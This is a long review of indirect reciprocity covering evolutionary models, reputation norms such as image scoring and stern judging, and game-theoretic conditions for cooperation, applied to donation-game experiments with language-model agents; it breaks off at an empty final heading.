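# When indirect reciprocity emerges among language-model agents: visible reputation and enforcement

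## Indirect reciprocity and how to recognise it among language-model agents

Indirect reciprocity is a form of cooperation in which individuals help those who have helped others. Helpers benefit later, when third parties treat them well because of their reputation. Evolutionary biologists use it to explain why people cooperate with strangers on a large scale. Nowak and Sigmund (2005), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*, say it also matters to economics because one-off dealings between strangers increasingly replace long-standing ones, and online auctions depend on reputation. Since late 2024, researchers have studied whether groups of agents built on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, also develop indirect reciprocity.

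Suppose a traveller's software agent has access to a paid flight-data service, and another user's agent asks it to run a search. The search would cost the traveller one unit of credit and save the other user five. The two agents will never meet again, so the other agent cannot return the favour. Judged on this exchange alone, the traveller's agent should refuse. It has a selfish reason to help only if other agents will learn what it did and treat it accordingly. That is harder to arrange for software than for people. As *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) points out, users can start and terminate agents at will, so an agent may have no stable reputation to protect.

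### The donation game

Researchers reduce such cases to the donation game, also called the donor game. One player, the donor, can pay a cost c to give another player, the recipient, a larger benefit b. With c = 1 and b = 5, a donor who helps loses 1 and the recipient gains 5, a joint gain of 4. If the donor refuses, both get 0. The donor always earns more in that round by refusing, but a player who gives once and receives once gains 4, while a group whose members always refuse earns nothing.

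In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents alternated between donor and recipient, and no two agents met more than once. When every donor helped, agents earned an average of 2.00 per round, which matches the 4 units over two rounds that b = 5 and c = 1 yield. Other experiments vary the game. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), donors choose the size of their gift, and the program doubles it before passing it on.

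In direct reciprocity, A helps B and B later helps A. In downstream indirect reciprocity, A helps B, C learns of it, and C helps A because of A's reputation. In upstream reciprocity, often called "paying it forward", A helps B and B then helps C. B's choice depends on B's own recent experience, so no reputations are needed. *Network Homophily and the Evolution of the Pay-It-Forward Reciprocity* gives the example of people holding a door for those behind them, and describes gratitude as one proposed explanation. Harm can spread in the same way, as the title of *Individuals reciprocate negative actions revealing negative upstream reciprocity* indicates.

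The distinction matters because upstream reciprocity can increase helping in an experiment meant to study reputation. Nowak and Sigmund report that in many experiments, people who had just received a donation were more likely to make one. A study that Vallinder and Hughes cite found both upstream and downstream reciprocity in GPT-4. Below, "indirect reciprocity" means the downstream kind unless otherwise stated.

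### What a language-model agent is

In these studies, an agent is a language model together with a prompt that the experimenter's program assembles for each decision. The prompts used by Zhu and colleagues are typical. They contain the rules and payoffs of the game and state the agent's goal, which is to maximise its own long-run reward as a "self-interested, far-sighted, rational agent". They also include a memory of the agent's past interactions and, in some conditions, a log of public messages about other agents. The agent must choose "cooperate" or "defect" and briefly justify its choice. Its goal does not include cooperating or keeping track of reputations.

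Vallinder and Hughes added a step in which each agent first wrote a one-sentence strategy, and later prompts repeated that sentence next to the recipient's record. In one of their sample prompts, the agent holds 74 units, learns that the recipient gave 60% of its resources to its previous partner, and must decide how many units to give up.

The players in biological models are much simpler. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, gave each player an image score, which rose by one when the player helped and fell by one when it refused. A player's strategy was a whole number k, the lowest score a recipient could have and still get its help. Scores ran from −5 to +5, so a player with k = −5 helped everyone and a player with k = +6 helped no one. Each player's k was fixed for life. Strategies spread because players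 with higher payoffs left more offspring, who inherited the parent's k apart from rare mutations.

The modeller knows exactly why such a player helped. A language-model agent has no k, so researchers have to infer its rule from its choices across many prompts, and the justification it writes is only further evidence about that rule. The inferred rule may also depend on the prompt's wording. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, measured how far ten rounds of shared history made agents favour their own group when dividing ten points. For the small model gpt-4.1-mini, the effect was 3.77 points with the original prompt and −0.10 with a plain-prose version of the same task. Nine stronger models showed a clear effect under all four wordings Chen tried, so the problem is worst for the small and older models on which much of the early work relied.

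### Seeing a record, judging it and acting on it

Suppose a donor learns that the recipient refused to help someone in the previous round. The donor must judge that refusal and then decide whether to help. Under image scoring, any refusal lowers a player's standing. Under other social norms, refusing a known defector is justified and does not lower the refuser's standing, but a donor can apply such a norm only if it also knows the reputation of the player who was refused. The donor may also act against its judgment, by helping a recipient it thinks badly of or keeping its money when it thinks well of the recipient.

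These steps are easy to confuse because failure at any of them can produce the same result, help that does not vary with the recipient's record. Showing agents full histories establishes only that they could see them. Asking a model whether it approves of an act measures its judgement when nothing is at stake.

If everyone in a population behaves well, observers cannot tell how its members would treat someone who behaves badly. Chen's results for GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, illustrate this. In groups that generated their own history, the model split the points five and five in 590 of 592 replies, which could be mistaken for indifference to what others had done. Because the agents all split evenly, there were few records of unfair conduct for the model to react to. When Chen instead supplied scripted histories of polarised groups, the same model responded strongly.

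### Refusing help and paying to punish

A donor can respond to a bad reputation by refusing help. In the donation game above, that saves the donor 1 and denies the recipient 5. In costly punishment, the punisher gives up some of its own payoff to reduce someone else's. Vallinder and Hughes included this option in one version of their game, where a donor could spend x units to remove 2x from the recipient. Neither player received the units spent or removed.

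However, a donor who refuses to help a defector may lose help later if others judge only by acts, because the donor then looks like a defector too. Nowak and Sigmund therefore describe refusal under such a rule as a costly form of punishment. Where the community accepts justified defection, the donor doesn't lose help by refusing, and Nowak and Sigmund call refusal a "non-costly form of punishing free riders".

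Both kinds of response leave room for second-order free riders. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of players who always cooperate, which looks generous but leaves it to others to withhold help from defectors. Costly punishment also makes results harder to interpret, because agents may help to avoid losing resources to a punisher rather than to earn future help from third parties. Such cooperation may still be stable and worth having.

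### A test for indirect reciprocity

A high rate of cooperation is weak evidence of indirect reciprocity. In the baseline condition of *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), with no manager and no communication, Claude agents cooperated 100% of the time, GPT-4o agents 99.7%, Grok agents 16% and Qwen agents 0%. Tewolde and colleagues found that all the recent models they tested defected in one-shot social dilemmas. How much agents cooperate without a reputation system therefore depends heavily on the model and the game, and experimenters need to measure this before attributing cooperation to reputation. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) draws a related distinction, checking total cooperation first and then whether individual agents cooperate conditionally.

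Evidence of indirect reciprocity must meet three conditions: direct reciprocity cannot explain the help, donors treat good and bad records differently, and helping benefits the donor because of that difference.

Experimenters usually meet the first condition by never pairing the same agents twice. They also have to prevent agents from recognising old partners in other ways. When favouritism persisted after the group labels were hidden, earlier work interpreted it as a lasting group bias. Chen gave the candidates new aliases and found that the favouritism came from agents recognising named individuals.

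Testing the second condition requires comparing cases that differ only in the recipient's record. Holding the donor's history fixed also rules out upstream reciprocity as an explanation, since a donor that has just received help has the same reason to pass it on to a good recipient as to a bad one. Zhu and colleagues provide evidence of this kind from a running game, to which they added an agent that always refused to help. The other agents helped it less as its refusals accumulated.

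The third condition is that donors must favour agents of good reputation by enough to make helping worthwhile. Let donors help an agent of good reputation with probability g and one of bad reputation with probability h. If an agent's choice today determines its reputation for one later occasion as recipient, helping raises its expected payoff when (g − h)b > c. With b = 5 and c = 1, the gap must exceed 0.2. Donors who help 95% of good agents and 85% of bad ones do discriminate, but a gap of 0.1 returns only 0.5, which is less than c. If the reputation lasted for three such occasions, the same gap would return 1.5, which is more than c. The gain must also come through reputation, because a contract or a fine can make helping worthwhile even when no donor looks at anyone's record.

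Agents that help unconditionally can have a high cooperation count and still fail this test. In a game of ten rounds, twenty agents alternate between donor and recipient and meet a new partner each round, making 100 decisions to help or refuse. One agent starts as a donor and always refuses. In one group the other nineteen help everyone, while in another they see accurate records and help everyone except an agent that has refused someone of good reputation.

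| How the other nineteen behave | Acts of help out of 100 | Refuser's payoff | Its payoff if it had always helped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Help everybody | 95 | 25 | 20 |
| Refuse an agent with a bad record | 90 | 0 | 20 |

The generous group has the higher count, but its refuser collects five benefits worth 5 each, gives nothing and earns more than it would by helping. In the second group, the refuser gets no help after its first refusal. The count is lower there because the others turn it away five times, and those refusals make helping worthwhile. Unconditional generosity is also fragile. In Nowak and Sigmund's 1998 simulations, the spread of unconditional cooperators allowed defectors to return.

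No single kind of study can settle all of this. Theory can show which rules would sustain cooperation under stated assumptions, but not whether real agents follow them. Experiments with people and animals show actual behaviour, but the motives behind it are often mixed. Nowak and Sigmund, for example, describe people who gave even when they knew that nobody would hear of it. Experiments with language-model agents are much easier to control, since a researcher can change one line of a record and run the decision again, but the results may hold only for a particular model and prompt. Simulated societies are more lifelike because agents can talk, form groups and choose partners, but this also makes causes harder to separate. An audit that Chen cites found that 90% of studies of language-model societies broke at least one principle of validity. Systems in use have real stakes and real opportunities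 to cheat or start again under a new name, but there is rarely a matching system without reputations to compare them with, so they are better evidence of whether an arrangement survives than of why it does.

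## Evolutionary theory: how well reputations must be known and how they must be judged

The biologist Richard Alexander coined the term "indirect reciprocity" and argued in *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987) that moral systems rest on it, because members of a human group constantly reassess one another. In 1989, Boyd and Richerson modeled it as closed loops of help, in which A helps B, B helps C and C helps A. They concluded that such cooperation was unlikely because the loops had to be small and long-lasting. Nowak and Sigmund's 1998 model has no such loops. Every donor can look up a recipient's image score, so the return for a helpful act can come from anyone.

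Nowak and Sigmund's first simulation had 100 players with randomly chosen strategies, a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.1. In each generation the program drew 125 pairs of donor and recipient, so a player took part in 2.5 interactions on average and almost never met the same partner twice. After 166 generations every player had the strategy k = 0, which means helping anyone whose score is not negative. This result depended on donors looking at the recipient's score. When players could consult only their own scores, donors helped in fewer than 0.1% of interactions.

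### How often donors must recognise a defector

Nowak and Sigmund simplified the model so that they could work out analytically how well players must know each other's reputations. A player has a good reputation if it helped on its last turn as donor and a bad one if it refused. Discriminators help good recipients and refuse bad ones, while defectors refuse everyone. A donor knows the recipient's reputation with probability q. Otherwise, it assumes the recipient is good.

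Consider one defector in a large population of discriminators, where each player gives once and receives once per round. The discriminators all have good reputations, so they help each other and each earns b − c. The defector pays nothing, but donors help it only when they fail to recognise it, which happens with probability 1 − q. It therefore earns b(1 − q). Discriminators do better than the defector when

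b − c > b(1 − q), or more simply qb > c.

With b = 5 and c = 1, a discriminator earns 4. If donors recognise a defector with probability q = 0.1, the defector earns 4.5 and defection spreads. At q = 0.5, the defector earns 2.5 and defection dies out. The two payoffs are equal at q = 0.2. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, writes the condition for cooperation as q > c/b and presents it alongside Hamilton's rule, under which natural selection favours helping a relative if the degree of relatedness exceeds c/b. Nowak's condition is a special case of the earlier condition (g − h)b > c. When every donor discriminates, a good agent always gets help and a bad one gets it with probability 1 − q, so g − h = q.

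Defectors also profit from the good reputation that everyone has at the start, so players must live long enough for this advantage to wear off. Nowak and Sigmund found that the average number of rounds must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). With b = 5 and c = 1, this threshold is 2.3 rounds if q is 0.5, 9 if q is 0.25, and 41 if q is 0.21, which is just above the minimum value of q.

The reason donors lack information also matters. In the derivation above, a donor sometimes knows nothing about the recipient. In other settings, observers miss some acts but remember an agent's old reputation until they next see it act. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, compared the two cases and found that only unknown reputations make cooperation harder to sustain. If observers notice one act in ten, most refusals go unpunished, but a refusal they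 do notice gives the agent a bad reputation that lasts for ten turns as recipient on average. The expected loss is 0.1 × 10 × 5 = 5, the same as under full observation. If donors instead recognise a bad recipient one time in ten, the expected loss is only 0.5, which is less than the cost of helping.

That argument requires agents who stay around long enough to bear the loss. In one of Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, players had about 20 interactions in a lifetime, and an average of ten randomly chosen onlookers saw each interaction. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. In the larger groups, ten onlookers were a smaller share of future partners, and many donors knew nothing about the recipient they met.

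### Why universal defection is stable too

Even when qb exceeds c, cooperation may never get started. A lone discriminator among defectors loses c whenever it meets someone it doesn't recognise, and it gains nothing from its good reputation because nobody else acts on reputations.

Comparing a player who always helps with one who never does shows how many discriminators are necessary. Let x be the discriminators' share of the population. Helping reduces a player's payoff by c each turn. It affects how the player is treated only if the next donor is a discriminator and knows the player's reputation, which happens with probability qx. Always helping therefore gives the higher payoff when bqx > c, or x > c/(bq). This matches the threshold that Nowak and Sigmund derived, provided that players live for many rounds. With b = 5 and c = 1, discriminators must make up more than 20% of the population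 if everyone's reputation is known, and more than 40% if q is 0.5.

Sigmund (2012), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, describes the contest between discriminators and defectors as bistable, meaning that whichever type is common enough at the start takes over. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), who extended the theory to groups in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, note that unconditional defection is stable under any social norm, however sophisticated. So a population with perfect records and an excellent norm can still remain stuck in defection if too few of its members use them.

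### The trouble with image scoring

In 2001 Leimar and Hammerstein pointed out a flaw in image scoring. A player who wants to keep a good score should not refuse to help defectors.

Suppose a donor recognises a defector in a population of discriminators who see every act. Refusing to help saves the donor 1 now but gives it a bad reputation, so it loses 5 the next time it needs help. The donor therefore does better by helping the defector. Under image scoring, donors earn the same credit whoever they help. A selfish donor should therefore help everybody if a good score is worth more than c, the payoff given up by helping, and nobody if it is worth less. It never gains by discriminating, even though cooperation depends on donors who discriminate.

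Unconditional helpers are second-order free riders, and under image scoring they keep their good score while discriminators lose theirs by refusing to help. When everyone cooperates without error, nobody has a bad score, so the two strategies behave alike and the share of unconditional helpers can drift upwards by chance. Errors can give unconditional helpers an advantage, because discriminators then refuse players who failed to help by accident. Once the share of discriminators falls below c/(bq), defectors can invade.

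In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations with mutation, this produced endless cycles, because discriminators could in turn displace the defectors. Cooperation was more robust when defectors tried to invade often. In each failed invasion, defectors exploit the unconditional helpers, which leaves discriminators more common, whereas a long period without invasions gives the helpers time to spread. Sigmund concludes that cooperation under this simple rule can last for some time but will eventually break down. Panchanathan and Boyd similarly concluded in *A tale of two defectors* (2003) that image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity once players make errors.

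### Standing and the leading eight

The economist Robert Sugden had described a remedy in 1986, a rule known as standing. Under this rule, a donor loses its good reputation only by refusing to help a recipient in good standing, so a justified refusal does not harm the donor's reputation. Panchanathan and Boyd found that standing is evolutionarily stable when errors occur.

Judging an act by the recipient's reputation requires second-order information, which can lead to a regress. The recipient's reputation depends on how it treated others, whose reputations mattered in turn. A stored label of "good" or "bad" ends this regress because observers can use it without retracing the history behind it. But the label must be correct, and observers must agree on it. Sigmund notes that many people in experiments seem content to judge by acts alone, possibly because anything more is mentally taxing.

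In papers published in 2004 and 2006, Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched for all the norms that could sustain cooperation as standing does. They considered assessment rules based on the donor's act, the recipient's reputation and the donor's own previous reputation. Each of these has two values, which gives eight situations. A rule assigns "good" or "bad" to each situation, so there are 2⁸ = 256 assessment rules. Donors also need an action rule, which specifies whether to help given their own reputation and the recipient's. There are 16 action rules, so the two kinds of rule can be combined in 4,096 ways.

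Only eight assessment rules could sustain cooperation when the whole population used them. These "leading eight" agree on the following points:

- A donor who helps a good recipient becomes good, whatever its reputation was before.
- A donor who refuses a good recipient becomes bad.
- A good donor who refuses a bad recipient remains good.

Players act in line with these judgments. Donors help good recipients, and good donors refuse bad ones. A player who fails to help by mistake can regain a good reputation by helping a good recipient once, so errors do no lasting harm. The third rule removes the penalty that makes image scoring unstable.

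The eight rules differ in three remaining situations: a good donor helps a bad recipient, a bad donor helps a bad recipient, or a bad donor refuses to help a bad recipient. Each can count as good or bad, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules, and under all of them the assessment depends on more than the act itself.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa's result shows that players who act differently cannot invade, but it leaves open whether players who judge differently can. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, have since characterised all the stable norms under public assessment. Their analysis reproduces the leading eight and extends to several kinds of error and to extra actions such as costly punishment. They also found norms under which a deviator gets the same payoff whatever it does.

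### One encounter under four norms

Much of the later work uses norms that ignore the donor's previous reputation. Four numbers fully describe such a norm, in this order: one for helping a good recipient, one for refusing a good recipient, one for helping a bad recipient and one for refusing a bad recipient. A 1 means that the donor becomes good, and a 0 means that it becomes bad. *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2025) concentrates on four such norms. All four begin with 1, 0, because under each of them a donor becomes good by helping a good recipient and bad by refusing one.

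Suppose Bob has refused to help someone in good standing, and everyone considers him bad. Carol, whose reputation is good, must decide whether to help him. Everyone sees her choice and judges it by the same norm. The next time she is a recipient, she gets help only if her reputation is good. The table gives Carol's reputation after each choice and her total payoff from both turns, with b = 5 and c = 1.

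| Norm | Vector | If Carol helps Bob | If Carol refuses Bob | Gain from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Image scoring | (1,0,1,0) | Good, 4 | Bad, 0 | −4 |
| Simple standing | (1,0,1,1) | Good, 4 | Good, 5 | 1 |
| Shunning | (1,0,0,0) | Bad, −1 | Bad, 0 | 1 |
| Stern judging | (1,0,0,1) | Bad, −1 | Good, 5 | 6 |

Under image scoring, Carol should help Bob even though he is a defector, so defectors would go unpunished. Simple standing gives her only a weak reason to refuse, because she loses just 1 unit by helping him. Unconditional helpers therefore remain almost as successful as discriminators. Under stern judging, she would also lose her good reputation by helping him, which deters second-order free riders much more strongly.

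Shunning makes refusal worthwhile too, but Carol loses her good reputation just because she met Bob. The next donor to meet Carol loses theirs the same way, so bad reputations spread. Shunning is not among the leading eight because it does not recognise justified defection. Simple standing and stern judging are the only two of the eight that ignore the donor's previous reputation.

In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) calculated how much cooperation each norm supports in an evolving population of 100 players with public reputations, b = 5c and error rates of 1%. Cooperation averaged about 0.96 under stern judging, 0.75 under simple standing, 0.51 under image scoring and 0.24 under shunning.

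### One mistaken judgment among private observers

These results assume public assessment, meaning that players may make mistakes, but everyone makes the same mistake about the same player. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) dropped that assumption in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*. Each of their players kept a private list of who was good and who was bad, missed some interactions and misread others.

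In a group of 50 players who use stern judging and all consider each other good, Ann might misread an act of help by Ben and become the only one who considers him bad. If Dan then helps Ben, the others approve, but Ann judges Dan bad for helping a bad player. If Ann has the chance to help Ben, she refuses and considers her refusal justified. The others see her refuse a good player, so they judge her bad and refuse to help her in turn. Ann still considers herself good, so she thinks their refusals are unjustified.

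Everyone in this example follows the same norm correctly after the first mistake. When opinions differ, observers see justified refusals as unjustified and punish them, a problem Pires and Santos call the "punishment dilemma".

Ann may also correct her mistake, because she restores Ben's reputation if he gets a turn as donor and helps someone she considers good. Hilbe and colleagues calculated that, under stern judging, a population of N players recovers from a single disagreement with probability 1 − 1/N if no further errors occur and everyone sees every act. Otherwise the group ends in complete segregation, with Ann considering everyone else bad and everyone else considering her bad. By their formula, a group of 50 players has a 98% chance of recovery, which takes about 175 interactions on average.

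New errors arrive much faster than that. In a population of 50, if onlookers see 90% of interactions and misread 5% of what they see, each interaction produces more than two misreadings on average. Hundreds more appear before the first disagreement is resolved.

Sigmund roughly calculates where this leads. Let p be the probability that one player considers another good. Under stern judging, an observer approves of a donor's act exactly when the two agree about the recipient. If their opinions are independent, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Reputations settle when this equals p, which happens at p = 1 and p = 1/2. If intended help has even a small chance of failing, only p = 1/2 remains. Discriminators and defectors are then both considered good half the time, but defectors save the cost of helping. The condition (g − h)b > c can therefore fail even when players observe almost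 everything, because good conduct no longer improves how they are treated.

Under simple standing, the same calculation gives p = 1/(1 + √ε), where ε is the chance that intended help fails. At ε = 0.01, players consider each other good 91% of the time. Helping always earns a good reputation under this norm, so Ann would not have turned against Dan, and Ben could have redeemed himself by helping anyone. A population of only image scorers ends with p = 0, because every refusal, whatever the reason, creates another bad score. Adding unconditional helpers can prevent this, since they give players with bad scores a chance to help someone again.

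Simple standing has a different weakness, which is that a defector gains a good reputation by refusing to help someone with a bad one. This happens more often when there are more defectors. Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations with equal numbers of norm followers, unconditional helpers and defectors. Followers of simple standing considered 31% of the defectors good. For stern judging the figure was 50%, as Sigmund's calculation would suggest.

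They then let players imitate more successful ones, with b = 5 and c = 1. Simple standing accounted for 0.5% of the population over the long run and stern judging for practically none. Among the leading eight, only "consistent standing" did well, reaching 89%. Like stern judging, it requires good donors to refuse bad recipients, but it requires bad donors to help them, which gives players more chances to recover. Even where consistent standing was common, cooperation rarely exceeded 65%. Disagreements under this norm were always resolved eventually, but so slowly that further errors accumulated. A higher benefit did not solve the problem, because it allowed unconditional helpers to invade.

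Later analysis is somewhat more favourable to simple standing. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023) used mathematical analysis instead of simulations and found that simple standing can be stable under private assessment, whereas stern judging cannot. This is compatible with simple standing's poor result in the simulations, because Hilbe and colleagues also tested whether a norm could recover after defectors had taken over, while stability concerns a norm that is already established. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) extended the analysis to all eight norms, testing each against unconditional helpers and defectors, and identified the judgments on which high or stable cooperation depends.

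The ranking of norms can therefore reverse when reputations become private. In the model of Pires and colleagues, a norm close to stern judging produced the most cooperation when reputations were public, but almost none when they were private. A norm close to image scoring produced only moderate cooperation with public reputations, but much less of it was lost when reputations were private.

### Bringing opinions back together

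The most direct remedy is for observers to talk to each other. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that norms which fail with private information may sustain full cooperation if players share what they know. Adding gossip to Sigmund's equation shows roughly how much gossip they need. Suppose donor and observer hold the same opinion of the recipient in a fraction s of cases because they have talked, and form independent opinions otherwise. If errors are rare and s is below one half, the share of good opinions under stern judging settles at 1/(2(1 − s)). That is 50% without gossip and only about 63% when s is 0.2. When s is above one half, disagreements die out faster than they spread and nearly everyone ends up with a good reputation, so gossip need not reach everyone.

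The argument that gossip helps by making opinions agree assumes that gossip is honest. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) describes two earlier simulation studies in which players could fake their own reputations or misrepresent those of others. Players tended to ignore outside information once it became unreliable, so even gossip that made their opinions agree would do little to change how they acted.

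A public institution can go further by assigning each player one reputation and broadcasting it. If everyone adopts these reputations, this restores the public assessment under which the leading eight work. The institution will sometimes be wrong, but its errors do not multiply as they do under private assessment. If it mistakenly labels Ben bad, everyone agrees that refusing him is justified, and he recovers after helping one good recipient. However, all cooperation then depends on a single judge, and a biased or corrupt institution could direct everyone's refusals at the wrong players. Members who keep private lists can also still disagree with those who follow the broadcast.

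Pires and Santos studied a partial version of this remedy. They added an artificial agent with a fixed strategy to a population of adaptive players, who stand in for people. The agent may consist of many copies that all share the same opinions, and the other players judge it only by whether it helps. Cooperation rose under most of the norms they examined, even when only a small fraction of interactions involved the agent. The agent made the reputations of cooperators and defectors easier to tell apart, so more players recognised justified refusals. Pires and Santos obtained these results from a mathematical model and did not test them on people.

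### Forgiving errors without forgiving defectors

Other remedies limit the harm from differing opinions without eliminating the differences. For example, donors can sometimes help a recipient they consider bad. If they do so with probability e, the difference in how often good and bad agents receive help shrinks from q to q(1 − e), so agents still do better by helping when q(1 − e)b > c. With b = 5, c = 1 and q = 0.5, donors could forgive up to 60% of the bad recipients they recognise before agents did better by defecting.

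There is less room for generosity when opinions are private, because errors have already reduced the gap. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (2021) compared two kinds of generosity: helping players with bad reputations, and occasionally giving a good reputation to a player whom the norm marks as bad. Generous judgments mostly added noise and let defectors invade. Limited generous help benefited a few of the leading eight but did not produce full cooperation.

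Graded scores reduce the effect of a single mistake, because a player with a long record of helping loses only a little after one refusal, whether the refusal was real or an observer misread it. Sigmund also cites Berger's work showing that a tolerant form of image scoring, based on two of the recipient's past acts, can stably sustain cooperation without second-order information.

However, a player can exploit this tolerance. Under Nowak and Sigmund's scoring, someone with a score of +5 can refuse five times and still get help from donors with k = 0. Some of their simulations let players stop helping once their own scores were high enough. With perfect information, players using the most common strategy helped acceptable recipients only while their own scores were below 1, and donors helped in 55% of interactions. When only some players saw each act, those using the most common strategy kept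 helping until their scores reached 4, because others might not have seen their earlier help.

*Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021) analyses the extreme case, in which reputations and amounts of help can take any value on a scale. If reputations respond weakly to new behaviour, or donors respond weakly to reputations, cooperation is stable only at a higher ratio of benefit to cost. The model also helps to explain why some of the leading eight recover faster than others. The speed of recovery depends largely on how observers judge a good donor who helps a bad recipient, the judgment that turned Ann against Dan.

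In 2020, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky instead asked what players could achieve with simple records, which contain only a player's own past acts. Nobody has to judge whether a refusal was justified, so players can't disagree about that. They cooperate when both partners have few enough defections on record, and defect otherwise.

Whether this rule works depends on the game. Suppose both partners choose at the same time, and a player gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator and loses 3 by cooperating with a defector. If a clean record is worth 2, the player will cooperate with a good partner, because the record is worth more than the gain from defecting. It will defect against a bad partner, because losing the clean record is better than losing 3. Simple records can therefore support cooperation when a player loses more by cooperating with a defector than it gains by defecting against a cooperator.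 In the donation game, helping reduces the donor's payoff by c whether the partner is good or bad. A clean record cannot be worth both more and less than c, so simple records do not give donors a strict reason to discriminate.

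## Game theory: when helping pays for a self-interested agent

In an evolutionary model, a strategy spreads because its users do well, and no player has to understand why. Language-model agents are closer to the players of game theory, who know the rules and can work out which choice will benefit them. Game theorists ask which strategies such players would stick to. The usual standard is subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating at any point of the game, including points reached only after someone has misbehaved. Cooperation often depends on the threat of refusing help, and this standard excludes threats that nobody would want to carry out.

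Zhu and colleagues proved four propositions about a donation game in which agents alternate between giving and receiving and never meet the same partner twice. Each agent has a discount factor γ, meaning that it values a reward in the next round at γ times the same reward now. With γ = 0.9, an agent values 5 units next round at 4.5 units now. The discount factor can also represent the probability that there will be a next round.

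### A known last round

If the agents know which round is the last, universal defection is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, even when everyone sees every act. In a game of ten rounds, a donor in round ten will never need help again, so it refuses. Donors in round nine can foresee that a good record will earn them nothing in round ten, so they refuse too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one.

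The argument fails if another round is always possible, so it matters whether an experiment's wording tells agents how long the game is. Agents that cooperate when they know the length may be generous or may not have reasoned ahead to the last round, but they are not playing the equilibrium of a purely selfish game. Zhu and colleagues raise this objection to Vallinder and Hughes's experiment.

### When only the two parties see the act

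Zhu and colleagues prove that, even in an endless game, universal defection is still the only subgame perfect equilibrium if only the donor and the recipient see what the donor did. The recipient never meets the donor again, and later partners don't know what the donor did, so helping lowers the donor's payoff by c and brings no later benefit.

Their proof assumes that the recipient's reaction never reaches the donor, but it might in a small community where partners can meet again. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community can sustain cooperation even when each member knows only its own experience. *Lecture 16* (Pei, 2023) describes the strategy, known as contagion. Everyone starts by cooperating, but a player who meets a defection defects against everybody from then on. Its partners do the same, and the defection eventually comes back to whoever started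 it, so sufficiently patient players have no reason to defect first.

It is hard to get players to pass the defection on, because someone who has just met the first defector may prefer to keep cooperating to slow the collapse. In Kandori's version, players are sure to pass it on only if they lose enough by cooperating with a defector, compared with what they could gain by defecting. The necessary loss becomes implausibly large as the community grows. If two players make donations to each other at the same time, the loss and the gain are both c, so the loss can't exceed the gain.

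Ellison solved this problem in 1994 by adding occasional amnesties, after which everyone cooperates again. Because the punishment is milder, players are more willing to carry it out, and patient players can then cooperate whatever the size of the loss. Cooperation in Ellison's version also survives rare mistakes. A few agents that always defect are harder to deal with, because players who suspect they are present may see no point in cooperating after an amnesty.

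Contagion resembles harmful upstream reciprocity, because the player punishes every partner, including those who have always cooperated. It is therefore not indirect reciprocity in the sense used here. Kandori's other main result is closer to a reputation system. If each agent carries a label, such as a reputation, membership or licence, and the community systematically updates these labels, it can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome.

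### The threshold with public records

Zhu and colleagues' remaining propositions concern endless games with public information. If everyone sees every act, or if recipients publicly report what donors did, cooperation can be a subgame perfect equilibrium when γ ≥ c/b.

Suppose an agent is about to act as donor, and everyone will refuse it in future if it refuses now. If it helps now and in all its later turns as donor, it pays c now, receives b in the next round, pays c in the round after, and so on. The value of this sequence is

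−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

Each pair of rounds is worth γb − c at its start, and each later pair counts γ² times as much as the one before. Refusing is worth 0, because the agent gives up nothing and never gets help again. Helping is therefore at least as good as refusing when γb ≥ c, or γ ≥ c/b.

With b = 5 and c = 1, the threshold for γ is 0.2. At γ = 0.5, helping is worth 1.5/0.75 = 2, so the agent should help. At γ = 0.1, it is worth about −0.5, so the agent should refuse. If donors recognise a bad recipient only with probability q, a bad reputation does the agent less harm, and the condition becomes γq > c/b, as *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) states. At γ = 0.5, donors must recognise more than 40% of bad recipients for helping to be worthwhile.

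The proof for public records uses the threat that everyone will refuse to help forever once anyone has refused. This threat is credible because nobody gains by being the only helper, but one mistake would end all cooperation. For gossip, Zhu and colleagues use a narrower rule, under which donors refuse only recipients that someone has reported for defecting.

As written, the narrower rule has the same flaw as image scoring. If a donor refuses a known defector, the defector truthfully reports the refusal, and the donor loses all future help. At γ = 0.5, refusing is worth 0 and helping the defector is worth 2, so the donor should help, and the threat to refuse defectors is not credible.

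Simple standing, which excuses justified refusals, fixes the argument without changing the threshold, but it requires second-order information. Whatever has happened before, an agent that helps a good recipient gives up c now and gains b in the next round, while an agent that refuses a bad recipient loses nothing.

Gossip also has to be honest. In the proof, a recipient won't meet the donor again, so it earns the same whether it lies or tells the truth, and self-interest gives it no reason to prefer either. If writing a report lowered its payoff even slightly, it would do better to stay silent.

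### Repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts

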